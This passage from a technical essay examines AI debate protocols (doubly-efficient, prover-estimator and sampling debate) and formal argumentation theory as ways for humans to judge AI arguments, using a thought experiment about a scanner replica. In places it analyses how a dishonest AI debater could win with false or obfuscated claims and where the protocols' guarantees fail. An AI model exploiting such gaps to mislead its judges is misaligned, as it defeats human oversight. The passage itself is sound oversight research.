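The 100-step argument fails badly by this standard. If each judgement drops from 100% to 99%, the conclusion drops from 100% to 37%, so K must be more than 63. K² is then about 4,000, far more than the 100 judgements needed to check everything. If the final probability were the average of the 100 judgements, K would be about 1.

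Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. They leave open what happens when those judgements are wrong on some questions.

### Prover-estimator debate: putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims and made Bob's job easier. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how probable each one is, but never has to identify the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error. In the last round, a human judgement shows how far off Bob was.

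Suppose Alice has 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only one percentage point, so she earns almost nothing. The general proof shows that, whatever Alice does, Bob can find estimates that she can't on average tell apart from the truth. He needs somewhat more computation than she does, and the extra amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice would have to spread 100 steps over several rounds.

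Bob's new power can also defeat good arguments, because he can make a sound conclusion look doubtful by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim. The proof therefore requires an honest Alice to have a stable argument. If each subclaim differs from the truth with probability at most ε, the conclusion must differ with probability at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

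For example, suppose we judge that a drug works if most studies find that it does, and 200 of 300 studies do. Removing the majority would require overturning 50 of those 200, or a quarter of them, which gives a ρ of 4. When a conclusion needs 100 steps to all hold, ρ is 100, because one bad step that could be anywhere ruins the conclusion, even though each step has only a 1% chance of being the bad one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

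False claims lose on average, even when the argument for them is unstable. True claims may also lose if Alice has only an unstable argument for them, or doesn't know whether her own subclaims are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety, and they think people should distrust any argument that depends on very precise combinations of imprecise judgements.

The guarantee concerns Alice's average reward over many questions, so she could still win with a false answer to a particular one. But her average stays below a known threshold unless she is usually right. Developers without an answer key to the original questions could therefore use this average to tell whether training had worked, as long as they could trust the human judgements in the final rounds.

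### The October 2026 protocol: sampling the steps

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a guarantee for every individual question. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. He doesn't need to know or guess which subclaim is false.

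Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support some method, when fewer than half do. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob can object that her claim is too sensitive to error.

If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds of splitting, each debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to expose a liar. Running about 190 debates would expose a liar with 95% probability, whereas checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or almost a million.

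In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice lies. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can need substantially fewer human judgements. For a long argument in which every step must hold, that means checking nearly every step, as Barnes and Christiano had feared.

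A second debater may be unnecessary when an argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion would still hold if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, gives a way for a single AI to prove its answer in this case.

But Li and colleagues assume that a person always gives the same correct answer to the same small question. If the judge instead made a mistake in 1% of debates, an honest Alice would get through 190 debates without a loss only about 15% of the time. Each further check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but gives a true claim another chance to fail. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a person who questions one AI. It excludes statements with no definite truth value.

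### The guarantees applied to the woman in the scanner

In the scanner debate, the last step is the intuition that whether I survive cannot depend on what happens to someone else. The debaters can break this down a little further. Everyone can agree that the button in Oslo changes nothing in Lisbon, but there is no way to check whether something that changes nothing in a person can determine who that person is.

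All three repairs treat human judgement on such a step as correct by definition, so an intuition counts as true if the judge finds it compelling. The proofs can therefore guarantee at most that a verdict matches what the judge's own small judgements imply. That may be nearly enough for someone who thinks the answer depends on human attitudes. For anyone else, it leaves open whether those judgements are right, and the proofs would not stop a systematic error in them from affecting the verdict.

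Doubly-efficient debate then becomes a way of predicting opinion. If Alice says that 60% of people will share the intuition and about 60% do, she wins the dispute over that step. The protocol treats disagreement among raters as noise, whether they disagree because some read carelessly, as might happen with the caffeine study, or because they hold different views about identity, as may happen here.

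The theorem also covers only questions on which the whole procedure gives one answer at least two-thirds of the time. Suppose a yes answer requires two judgements: that memory and character are enough when there is only one copy, and that survival can depend on events elsewhere. If 70% of raters accept each judgement, and the two are independent, the procedure gives yes 49% of the time. The argument is short enough to be stable in the technical sense, with a K of about 2. But if rewording the questions raised or lowered both acceptance rates by five percentage points, the result would change to 56% or 42%, and the theorem doesn't cover results in that range.

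Prover-estimator debate and the October 2026 protocol have a more basic problem, because they assume that different correct ways of splitting a question lead to the same answer. Many people would accept each of these statements on its own:

- Anyone with all of the woman's memories and character is her.
- Two separate copies cannot both be her.
- Whether she survives cannot depend on what happens to someone else.

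Alice can defend yes with the first statement. She can also defend no with the other two, since if neither of two equal copies would be her, and the second copy can't make the difference, a single copy wouldn't be her either. A judge who accepts all three statements will approve every step of either argument, so whichever side Alice defends will win. The proofs don't apply to such a judge, because the judge's views don't determine one correct answer. Somebody would first have to decide which statement to give up, which would mean answering most of the original question.

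If the judge's intuitions are consistent, weaker guarantees still hold. Prover-estimator debate would, on average, stop Alice from gaining by making claims that conflict with those intuitions, though it might also reject some claims that agree with them. Given enough debates, the October 2026 protocol would detect such a conflict on any particular question. The guarantees are not weakened for steps that depend on logic or agreed facts. If the copies in Lisbon and Oslo are both the woman, they are the same person, and a debater who denies it should lose. But neither debater needs to be lying about the final intuition, so the conjecture that lies are hard to defend gives no reason to expect the better view of it to win.

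These repairs would also have left Bob no turn to make the objection that did most to advance the scanner debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate lacks the argument and counterargument of the original proposal. In that protocol, Bob can give a low probability to the claim that memory and character are enough, but he can't bring up the second copy himself. In the October 2026 protocol, he can select that claim for the next round, but Alice then chooses how to split it.

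## Deciding a debate from which arguments attack which

The debate about the woman in the scanner made progress through objections and replies. One way to decide such a debate is to record which argument attacks which, then work out which arguments survive. Dung (1995) gave the standard method in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, inspired by the old saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best".

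Dung's opening example is a quarrel between two people, here called Ivan and Anna, whose countries are at war. Ivan says his government can't negotiate with Anna's because hers doesn't recognise his. Anna replies that Ivan's government doesn't recognise hers either. These arguments attack each other, and neither speaker can blame the other without accepting the same blame. Ivan then says that Anna's government is a terrorist one, which would justify his government's refusal. If Anna has no answer, Ivan wins because he had the last word.

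### Frameworks, defence and extensions

Dung ignores the content of the arguments and keeps only the pattern of attacks. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a record of which argument attacks which, and people usually draw it as a graph of points joined by arrows. For any set S of these arguments:

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument if, for everything that attacks the argument, something in S attacks the attacker.
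- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

A preferred extension is a position that someone could hold without contradiction and defend against every recorded attack. Every framework has at least one, and some have several. The grounded extension is more cautious, and each framework has exactly one. Dung defines it with a "characteristic function" F, where

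F(S) = the set of all arguments that S defends.

The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. If the number of arguments is finite, we can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. The first application gives the arguments that nothing attacks, because they need no defence. Each later application adds the arguments that the current set defends.

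In the scanner debate, (a) is the claim that the replica is the woman because her memory and character carry over. The objection about two copies, (b), attacks (a). The repair, (c), attacks (b) by requiring that there be only one copy. Stopping there gives

F(∅) = {c}
F({c}) = {a, c}
F({a, c}) = {a, c}.

Nothing attacks (c), so it goes into the grounded extension first. It attacks (b), the only attacker of (a), so (a) goes in next. The grounded extension is {a, c}, and the debater who says yes wins.

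Now add (d), the objection that whether I survive cannot depend on what happens to someone else. It attacks (c), and the calculation becomes

F(∅) = {d}
F({d}) = {b, d}
F({b, d}) = {b, d}.

This time (d) enters the set first and defends (b) against (c). Nothing in the set defends (a) against (b), so (a) stays out and the debater who says no wins.

### The verdict depends on where the debate stops

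When each argument attacks only the one before it, the opening argument is in the grounded extension if the number of arguments is odd and outside it if the number is even, so each new argument reverses the verdict. With a three-turn limit, the verdict is that the replica is the same person as the woman, but with a four-turn limit, it is that the replica is someone else.

It is reasonable for a good objection to change the verdict. Dung's theory belongs to the study of nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. Someone who has heard (a), (b) and (c) but not (d) may be right to say yes for now. But a debate may stop for a reason unrelated to the arguments, such as a word limit. If both debaters can always think of one more objection, whoever has the last turn then wins, and the verdict is no evidence about the answer. Real judges don't have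 to follow Dung's rule, and experiments can measure how much they favour the last speaker.

A debate that ends because one side has run out of objections is more informative, especially if that side is skilled and had plenty of time. But it shows only that this debater found no more objections. If both debaters are copies of one model, neither will raise an objection that the model can't think of.

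### When two intuitions attack each other

The calculation treated (d) as an attack on (c), but not the other way round. That is unfair to the debater who says yes, because the two claims contradict each other and some philosophers keep (c) and reject (d). Suppose we instead record them as attacking each other.

Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty, and so is the grounded extension. Dung illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. His being a Quaker suggests that he was a pacifist, but his being a Republican suggests that he wasn't. A cautious reasoner who knows nothing else accepts neither conclusion.

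There are two preferred extensions, {a, c} and {b, d}. In the first, (c) holds off (d) and also defends (a). In the second, (d) holds off (c) and so defends (b). A judge who has to name a winner has no basis for doing so. A judge who can write a report has more to offer:

- The arguments so far don't settle whether the replica is the woman.
- Anyone who says yes on these grounds must accept that survival can depend on what happens to someone else.
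- Anyone who says no on these grounds must reject the rule that survival requires there to be only one copy.
- Nobody can combine (a) with (d) unless they find another answer to (b).

The last point rules out a position that many people would probably find attractive before the debate.

The judge can also look for conclusions that hold on both positions. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, distinguishes a credulous reasoner, who accepts an argument if it is in at least one preferred extension, from a sceptical reasoner, who accepts it only if it is in all of them. Suppose the question is whether the machine's operator needs the woman's consent. The machine kills her if the replica isn't her, and it destroys her body even if the replica is her. Either position could support an argument for consent, so a sceptical reasoner can accept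 that conclusion without knowing who the replica is. The grounded extension would leave it out, because each argument for it starts from a disputed claim.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built a system that gives people something like the judge's report, though without Dung's mathematics. On the question of whether we should fear death, for example, the user first chooses whether to treat death as total annihilation or a transition to something else, then makes further choices until the system reaches an answer. The user can also go back and choose differently. In a study with 15 participants, some of whom wrote philosophical essays, people said this helped them see which decisions led to which answers. The study relied mainly on what participants made and how they described the experience, so it doesn't establish that they reached better answers.

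A report like this is useful as advice but harder to use for training, which needs a winner. The debate's designer has to add a rule for which side loses when the question remains open.

### A game that matches the grounded extension

Dung's definitions apply to a finished record of arguments, but a debate is a sequence of moves. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* connects the two with a game between a proponent, who defends an argument, and an opponent, who doubts it. The proponent can claim that an argument has to be the case. The opponent can reply that an argument attacking it can't be ruled out, but must withdraw that doubt once the proponent has established an argument against the attacker. The opponent must concede an argument after withdrawing every doubt about it.

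With only (a), (b) and (c) on record, the game goes as follows:

1. The proponent says that (a) has to be the case.
2. The opponent says that (b) can't be ruled out.
3. The proponent says that (c) has to be the case.
4. The opponent has no attack on (c), and so concedes (c), gives up (b) and concedes (a).

If (d) is also on record and attacks (c), the opponent uses it after the third move. The proponent has no reply and loses.

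If (c) and (d) attack each other, the proponent can only answer (d) by repeating (c). Caminada's rules end the game when either side repeats an argument in this way, and the proponent loses. Someone who tries to prove (b) also loses, because the opponent raises (c), the proponent answers with (d), and the opponent raises (c) again. So neither answer can win when its defender has to prove it.

Caminada proved that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, by Caminada and Podlaszewski, had earlier described a similar result in terms of persuading a "maximally sceptical opponent". In Caminada's game, a good strategy also keeps the discussion short, with two moves for each argument raised.

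A single win shows that the argument is in the grounded extension, even if the opponent plays badly, because the rules don't let the opponent concede until the proponent has dealt with every recorded attack. A single loss is weaker evidence, because the proponent may have had two possible replies and picked the one that led in a circle. The guarantee for wins is close to what the designers of AI debate want, since a false claim can't win through an opponent's carelessness. But AI debaters have no list of attacks to work through. They have to come up with the attacks, and a careless opponent may never think of the one that would defeat the claim.

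### What the graph cannot show

Caminada's game ends when a player runs out of recorded attacks, whereas the prime-counting debate ends with a fact the judge can check. The theorem is about the pattern of attacks, so it supports a conclusion about the world only if that pattern is right. Bench-Capon explicitly assumes that the two sides agree on which arguments to consider and which of them attack which. A judge who wants the truth also needs every relevant argument to be on record and every recorded attack to be a real objection.

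The graph doesn't show whether an argument is missing. With only (a), (b) and (c), it looks complete, and yes clearly wins the game. Only someone who thinks of (d) will see that the verdict could be reversed.

A bogus attack is just as damaging. Suppose the debater arguing yes answers (d) by saying that people only believe it because they have watched too many films about clones. If the judge records this as an attack on (d), the chain has five arguments and (a) is back in the grounded extension, as it would be after a strong refutation of (d). Debaters trained under this rule would learn to keep producing remarks that look like objections.

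So the judge still has to decide whether each attack is a good one. Sometimes logic settles that, as with (b), which anyone who defends (a) has to answer. But most of the debate was about whether (d) is a good objection to (c). The judge can use Dung's method to work out what follows from each answer to that question, but the method gives the true side no advantage when the judge chooses between them.

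### Attacks that succeed only for some audiences

In moral arguments, two people can agree that an objection is relevant but disagree about whether it is strong enough to defeat the argument. Bench-Capon handles this by attaching a value to each argument, such as saving life or respecting property. An audience is a ranking of these values. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's.

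Bench-Capon's example comes from a debate between legal theorists. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He is about to fall into a coma, so he enters the house of Carla, who is also diabetic and isn't at home, and takes some of hers. Four arguments follow, and each attacks the one before:

- Necessity: Hal was justified, because people may use someone else's property to save their own life.
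- Property: it is wrong to infringe other people's property rights.
- Compensation: if Hal pays Carla back, he hasn't infringed her rights.
- Poverty: nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he couldn't pay. And if he wouldn't have to pay when poor, he doesn't have to pay when he can afford it.

This chain has the same shape as the scanner debate. In Dung's original framework, the last argument, about poverty, defeats the compensation argument. That leaves the property argument unanswered, so the necessity argument fails. This is strange, because an argument meant to help Hal leads to a verdict against him.

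Adding values fixes this. The necessity and poverty arguments appeal to life, and the other two appeal to property.

| Argument | Its value | If life ranks first | If property ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Life | Accepted | Accepted |
| Property | Property | Accepted | Rejected |
| Compensation | Property | Rejected | Accepted |
| Poverty | Life | Accepted | Accepted |

For people who put life first, Carla's property rights matter but can't defeat the case for saving Hal. For people who put property first, the poverty argument can't defeat the demand for compensation, and compensation answers the complaint about Carla's rights. Both audiences agree that Hal was allowed to take the insulin but disagree about whether he has to pay for it.

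Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it and "subjectively acceptable" if only some do. "Objectively" here means only that the argument survives under every ranking of these values, given this list of arguments, and one new argument can change that. Suppose somebody objects that Hal put Carla's own life at risk. This objection also appeals to life, so it defeats the necessity argument for anyone who puts life first. The natural answer is that Carla had plenty of insulin left. Bench-Capon treats facts as a value that every audience must rank highest, because ignoring them would be wishful thinking, so this answer restores the agreement that Hal was justified. If nobody knows how much insulin Carla had, the two factual claims attack each other, and there are again two preferred extensions.

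Values can also break ties. Bench-Capon proved that each audience has exactly one preferred extension, provided that no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. The number of possible rankings grows quickly, from 2 with two values to 120 with five, so the method is most useful when a dispute involves only a few values.

How useful such a verdict is depends on what makes moral claims true. If their truth depends on what a person values, and we know how that person ranks those values, we can use the method to work out what the ranking implies for the arguments on record. On a moral realist view, one ranking may be correct and the others mistaken, and the method doesn't help us find out which. Agreement between audiences is useful on either view, because a judge can use it to identify disagreements about values that don't need settling. In the scanner debate, it is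 harder to see what the values would be. One could rank intuitions by how reluctant people are to give them up, but that ranking would almost entirely determine the verdict.

### Strong and weak arguments

Dung's framework treats weak and strong objections alike. Later versions give every argument a starting strength between 0 and 1 and let attacks lower it. Many also allow support, where one argument raises the strength of another.

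*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a debate about a carbon tax. The claim that the tax reduces emissions starts at 0.7. The argument that the revenue could pay for renewable energy supports it with strength 0.8, and the paper records an argument about costs to households and firms as an attack with strength 0.6. The paper's formula, called quadratic energy, takes the difference between support and attack, x = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and moves the claim a fraction x²/(1 + x²) of the way towards 1. That fraction is about 0.04, so the claim rises only to 0.712. If the attacks had been stronger than the support, the claim would have moved towards 0 instead.

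Another formula, DF-QuAD, gives larger changes. When an argument has one attacker and no support, its final strength is

starting strength × (1 − attacker's final strength).

Suppose all four arguments in the scanner debate start at 0.8. After (c), the final strength of (a) is 0.67. Adding (d) reduces it to 0.26, so a strong objection still reverses the verdict. If the remark about clone films has a strength of 0.1, using it to attack (d) raises (a) only to 0.30. Weak objections no longer change the winner, so debaters gain much less from having the last word.

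But the choice of formula also affects the result. With quadratic energy and the same starting strengths, (a) falls from 0.65 after (c) to 0.56 after (d). If the judge says yes whenever (a)'s strength is at least one half, the verdict is yes under quadratic energy but no under DF-QuAD. Nothing about personal identity favours either formula. Somebody also has to supply the starting strengths by rating each argument on its own.

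### Whether language models can build and use the graphs

Using these methods on thousands of debates would require a language model to turn transcripts into graphs. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (*Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, 2025) tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on 19 short debates from the DebatePedia collection and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. They gave each model a numbered list of the arguments and asked which ones attacked or supported which. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every link and adds no false ones.

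Adding worked examples to the instructions raised the models' average score from 0.31 to 0.71 on DebatePedia and from 0.36 to 0.59 on the play. The models did better on the play's shortest act, with 11 arguments, than on the acts with 33 and 39. They also seemed to rely on the order of the conversation. When the experimenters reordered the arguments without changing the links between them, one model became worse at ranking them by strength.

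Even in the shortest act, the models found only about three-quarters of the links. Under Dung's rule, a model that independently missed each attack in the full scanner debate a quarter of the time would wrongly accept (a) in about 39% of attempts, even if every attack it reported was real.

A newer model did better at a related task, checking finished graphs for errors of form. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, introduced faults, such as a link to an argument that didn't exist, into human-drawn graphs of 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught at least 96% of each kind of fault. It also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs as faulty, and on 6.2% of the correct graphs it gave different verdicts when asked the same question three times. An ordinary program found all the faults without false alarms, in about a thousandth of the time. Bąba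 and Chudziak recommend using programs for whatever they can check exactly. But no program can check whether a graph matches the text, so a well-formed graph that leaves out (d) would pass.

It is also safer to let a program compute which arguments survive than to ask a language model. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) turned attack graphs into puzzles about witnesses. Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and so on, and a witness is credible unless there is testimony that they are lying. On chains of 1 to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o got 72% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most models did better when the right answer was to believe Alice, because they tended to accept the first claim they read.

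In puzzles where several witnesses could accuse Alice, GPT-4o scored 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 87%, both below the 91% that always answering no would have scored. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved all 75 chains it was given and 92% of the branching puzzles that at least one of the other two got wrong. All three models are now old, and o1-preview's success suggests that language models were already overcoming their difficulty with these puzzles, which a short program can solve reliably.

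*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tests most directly whether the graphs improve a model's answers. It uses 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of debates and discussions, such as whether a reply changed somebody's mind on an online forum or whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. The model got 74% right by reading the transcript and answering directly. It did worse, at 65%, with an older graph-based method in which it invents arguments for and against an answer and combines their strengths.

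Han and colleagues then designed a method in which the model writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and rates both the arguments and the links between them. A second model's direct prediction sets the answer's starting strength, and DF-QuAD combines this with the ratings to calculate the answer's final strength. The method reached 78.4% accuracy, but the second model scored 77.0% on its own. When they replaced its prediction with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8%, about what the first model achieved without any graph. The graph mainly helped when the second model was unsure. Where that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

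The answer keys in these tests record what people decided. A model that predicts which side won over more of the audience has learned something about persuasion, and its predictions might be just as accurate if the audience was wrong. So even the improvement to 78.4% is not evidence that the graphs help a judge find the truth.

Han and colleagues also tried fact-checking, where the answer keys concern what is true. When two pieces of evidence conflicted, the one that a model rated more credible attacked the other, and a program computed the grounded extension. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article below it explained that he had torn his oesophagus by vomiting. One model rated the article's text more credible than the headline. A different model answered yes when given only the evidence, but correctly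 answered no when also given the credibility ratings and the grounded extension.

The gains were small overall. On the set of questions with the most conflicting evidence, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.3% when the answering model had ten pieces of evidence. On the other two sets, using the graph on every question slightly lowered accuracy. In 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the set, the grounded extension contained all the evidence, so the graph excluded nothing.

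A debate on a conceptual question will usually contain more conflicts than that for the graph to resolve. But in fact-checking, credibility gives a reason to let one piece of evidence attack another and not the reverse. The pepper case was easy once the article's text was rated higher than its headline. In the scanner debate, (c) and (d) have no similar measure of credibility, so deciding which should defeat the other means taking a side in the debate.

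## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

The last two arguments in the scanner debate contradict each other. Under (c), survival requires there to be only one copy, but under (d), survival cannot depend on what happens to someone else. If neither argument is clearly better, a judge who has to name a winner needs a rule for undecided questions. Courts handle the same problem with burdens of proof, which determine who has to prove what, and proof standards, which determine how strong the proof must be.

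### Three burdens of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for three different things, which Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, illustrate with a murder trial:

- The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the question is still open at the end. The prosecution has it, so a jury that can't make up its mind must acquit.
- The burden of production requires someone to offer a little evidence before the court will consider a point at all. The accused has it for self-defence, because prosecutors can't rule out every possible excuse in advance.
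- The tactical burden falls on whoever would probably lose if the trial stopped now. If a witness says that the victim had a knife, the prosecution needs a reply. If the prosecution finds a witness who says the accused had time to run away, the accused needs one, and might point out that this witness was the victim's friend.

Only the tactical burden moves back and forth between the parties. The law fixes the other two, and it can place them on different parties for different points. For example, a defendant who says she was insane when she agreed to a contract has to persuade the court of it, and she loses on that point if the evidence is balanced.

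Suppose the rules of the scanner debate put the burden of persuasion on the debater who says yes. That debater must also give some reason for saying yes, and (a), the point about memory and character, is enough. The tactical burden then passes to the opponent. It returns to the yes side after (b), the objection about two copies, passes to the opponent again after (c), and returns to the yes side after (d).

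How good a reply has to be depends on who has the burden of persuasion. That debater must remove doubt, while the opponent only has to raise it. If the burden is on the yes side, (d) only has to be about as good as (c), because no wins a standoff. If the burden is on the no side, (d) has to be better than (c), because yes would win a standoff on exactly the same arguments.

An answer that loses because its side didn't meet the burden of proof isn't necessarily false. In Prakken and Sartor's *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, if nobody meets a "default" burden, the claim is left unproved and the judge can remain agnostic. If an "inverted" burden isn't met, the judge has to accept the opposite claim. For example, Italian malpractice law requires doctors to prove that they were not negligent, so if the evidence is balanced, the court accepts that the doctor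 was negligent.

In the scanner case, a verdict of "no" would mean "nobody has shown that the replica is her" if the yes side has the burden of proof, as it does by default, and "the replica is not her" if the no side has it. A user who sees only "no" can't tell which it means.

### Who has to answer a question

Debaters also ask questions, and it isn't obvious when the other side has to answer. The philosopher Douglas Walton studied common patterns of argument, such as appeals to an expert, and the critical questions to ask about each, such as whether the expert is reliable. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes two theories of what happens when someone asks such a question. Either the argument fails until its proponent answers, or the questioner first has to back the question up with evidence.

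If a question alone is enough to make a debater defend a premise, the opponent can win a debate with a word limit by asking more questions than the debater has room to answer. If every question needs evidence, a debater can leave a doubtful premise unsupported and wait for somebody to disprove it. The Carneades model has different rules for three kinds of premise. The proponent must always support an ordinary premise. An assumption holds until somebody questions it. An exception counts only if the opponent produces evidence for it.

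This works well when everybody agrees which premises are exceptions, but in the scanner debate the two sides disagree. The debater who puts forward (c) in effect treats a second copy as an exception. On this view, memory and character are enough unless there is another copy, and in the original story there isn't one. The opponent uses (d) to deny that a second copy could be such an exception. Deciding before the debate who has to prove what would therefore settle part of the philosophical dispute.

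Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested nine AI models on 200 moral dilemmas without clear answers. Each model gave a verdict with reasons. A judge model identified the type of argument and asked the critical questions that go with it. Two judge models scored the replies on whether the claims were reasonable to believe, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion. The models generally defended themselves well. When they failed, it was mostly because they hadn't given enough support for their conclusion.

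The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, though both were also among the nine models. The experiment measured how well a model meets the tactical burden, which doesn't require an answer key. But a utilitarian and someone who believes in strict duties could reach opposite verdicts and both score highly, so the test can't establish which is right.

### Proof standards as formulas

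Someone who has the burden of persuasion also needs to know how much proof is enough. In Carneades, this depends on how the best argument for a claim compares with the best argument against it, counting only arguments whose premises hold up. The 2007 version ranks the arguments. A later version, which Prakken and Sartor set out, gives them numerical weights and adds thresholds α, β and γ, which the audience chooses.

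Suppose the best argument for yes has a weight of 0.7 and the best argument against it has a weight of 0.5. Clear and convincing evidence here requires a margin β of 0.3.

| Standard | What the claim needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for it holds up | Pass |
| Preponderance of the evidence | for > against | Pass |
| Clear and convincing evidence | for > against, for > α, and for − against > β | Fail |
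| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence, and against < γ | Fail |
| Dialectical validity | At least one argument for it holds up, and none against it does | Fail |

The yes side's argument is rated 0.7 and the no side's 0.5. If yes has to meet the clear and convincing standard, it loses despite having the better argument, because the standard requires a margin of more than 0.3. To reach that margin, yes would have to raise its own argument above 0.8 or bring its opponent's below 0.4. If the burden is on no instead, yes wins, because no has the weaker argument and fails even the preponderance test.

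A claim and its opposite can both have a scintilla of evidence, so this standard is reasonable for the burden of production but useless for deciding which side wins. Gordon and colleagues originally defined three standards: scintilla of evidence, dialectical validity, and "best argument", which corresponds to preponderance of the evidence. They don't claim that these match the standards courts use.

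Only the best argument on each side counts, so a debater gains nothing by adding ten weak objections. But good arguments don't add up either. Six independent reasons, each with a weight of 0.6, would lose to a single opposing reason with a weight of 0.65. That seems wrong when the case for an answer consists of many moderately good reasons, as it often does in ethics and in planning for AI safety.

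Prakken and Sartor also criticise Carneades because it assigns each statement a proof standard without first establishing which side has to prove it. They instead make the standard part of the record of attacks. Suppose (c) weighs 0.7, (d) weighs 0.5, and the yes side has the burden of proof. Under preponderance, (c) defeats (d) and (d) doesn't defeat (c), so (c) is in the grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments. If the required margin is 0.3, each defeats the other and neither is in the extension. A proof standard can therefore determine whether a conflict is a standoff, but somebody still has to supply the weights and choose the margin.

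### Choosing a standard from the cost of mistakes

Decision theory offers a way to choose. Suppose an AI company is considering whether to let its current models do most of the safety research on their successors, and the claim under debate is that this would be safe. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Then

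expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × A

expected cost of rejecting = p × R.

Accepting is better when (1 − p) × A < p × R, which rearranges to

p > A / (A + R).

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is a probability of 0.5, much like the preponderance standard. If wrongly accepting is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. At 0.9, a 10% chance of wrongly accepting is as bad as a 90% chance of wrongly rejecting.

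How probable a claim must be before the company acts on it depends on the decision, so one debate can support some uses of a claim and not others. A probability of 0.8 might justify a small trial that the company can stop at any time. It wouldn't justify giving the models control of the whole research programme if a mistake there would be nine times as bad as needless caution, because the threshold would then be 0.9.

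### Where the probability would come from

The weights in Carneades are not probabilities. Prakken and Sartor use them only as shorthand for judgments such as "much stronger", and the weights in the example add up to 1.2. Dividing 0.7 by 1.2 would give "yes" a score of 58%, but there is no reason to think it is 58% likely to be true.

A better source would be the judge's track record. If the true side wins 70% of debates on checkable questions, whether the true answer is yes or no, three independent verdicts for yes would raise the probability of yes from 50% to about 93%, above the 0.9 threshold. But three debates between the same models about the same puzzle aren't independent. The 70% also comes from a different kind of question, and starting from 50% is an assumption about personal identity.

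It isn't even clear what the probability p would mean for a moral or philosophical claim. A weather forecaster's "90%" is accurate if it rains on about nine in ten of the days given that forecast, but nobody can check moral or philosophical claims this way. Prakken and Sartor, writing about legal proof, allow that reasoning about facts may be probabilistic in principle, but they think reasoning about norms is different. If moral truths depend on what people would value after reflection, p can be the chance that a person would accept the claim after reflecting, which researchers could at least try to estimate. For a moral realist, p is a degree of confidence, and nobody has a record of past successes with which to check whether that confidence is justified.

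People can sometimes decide without knowing the exact probability that a claim is true. If every estimate they find reasonable is between 0.6 and 0.8, the claim passes a threshold of 0.5 and fails one of 0.9, whichever estimate is best. The exact probability matters only when the reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

### What silence reveals about unequal debaters

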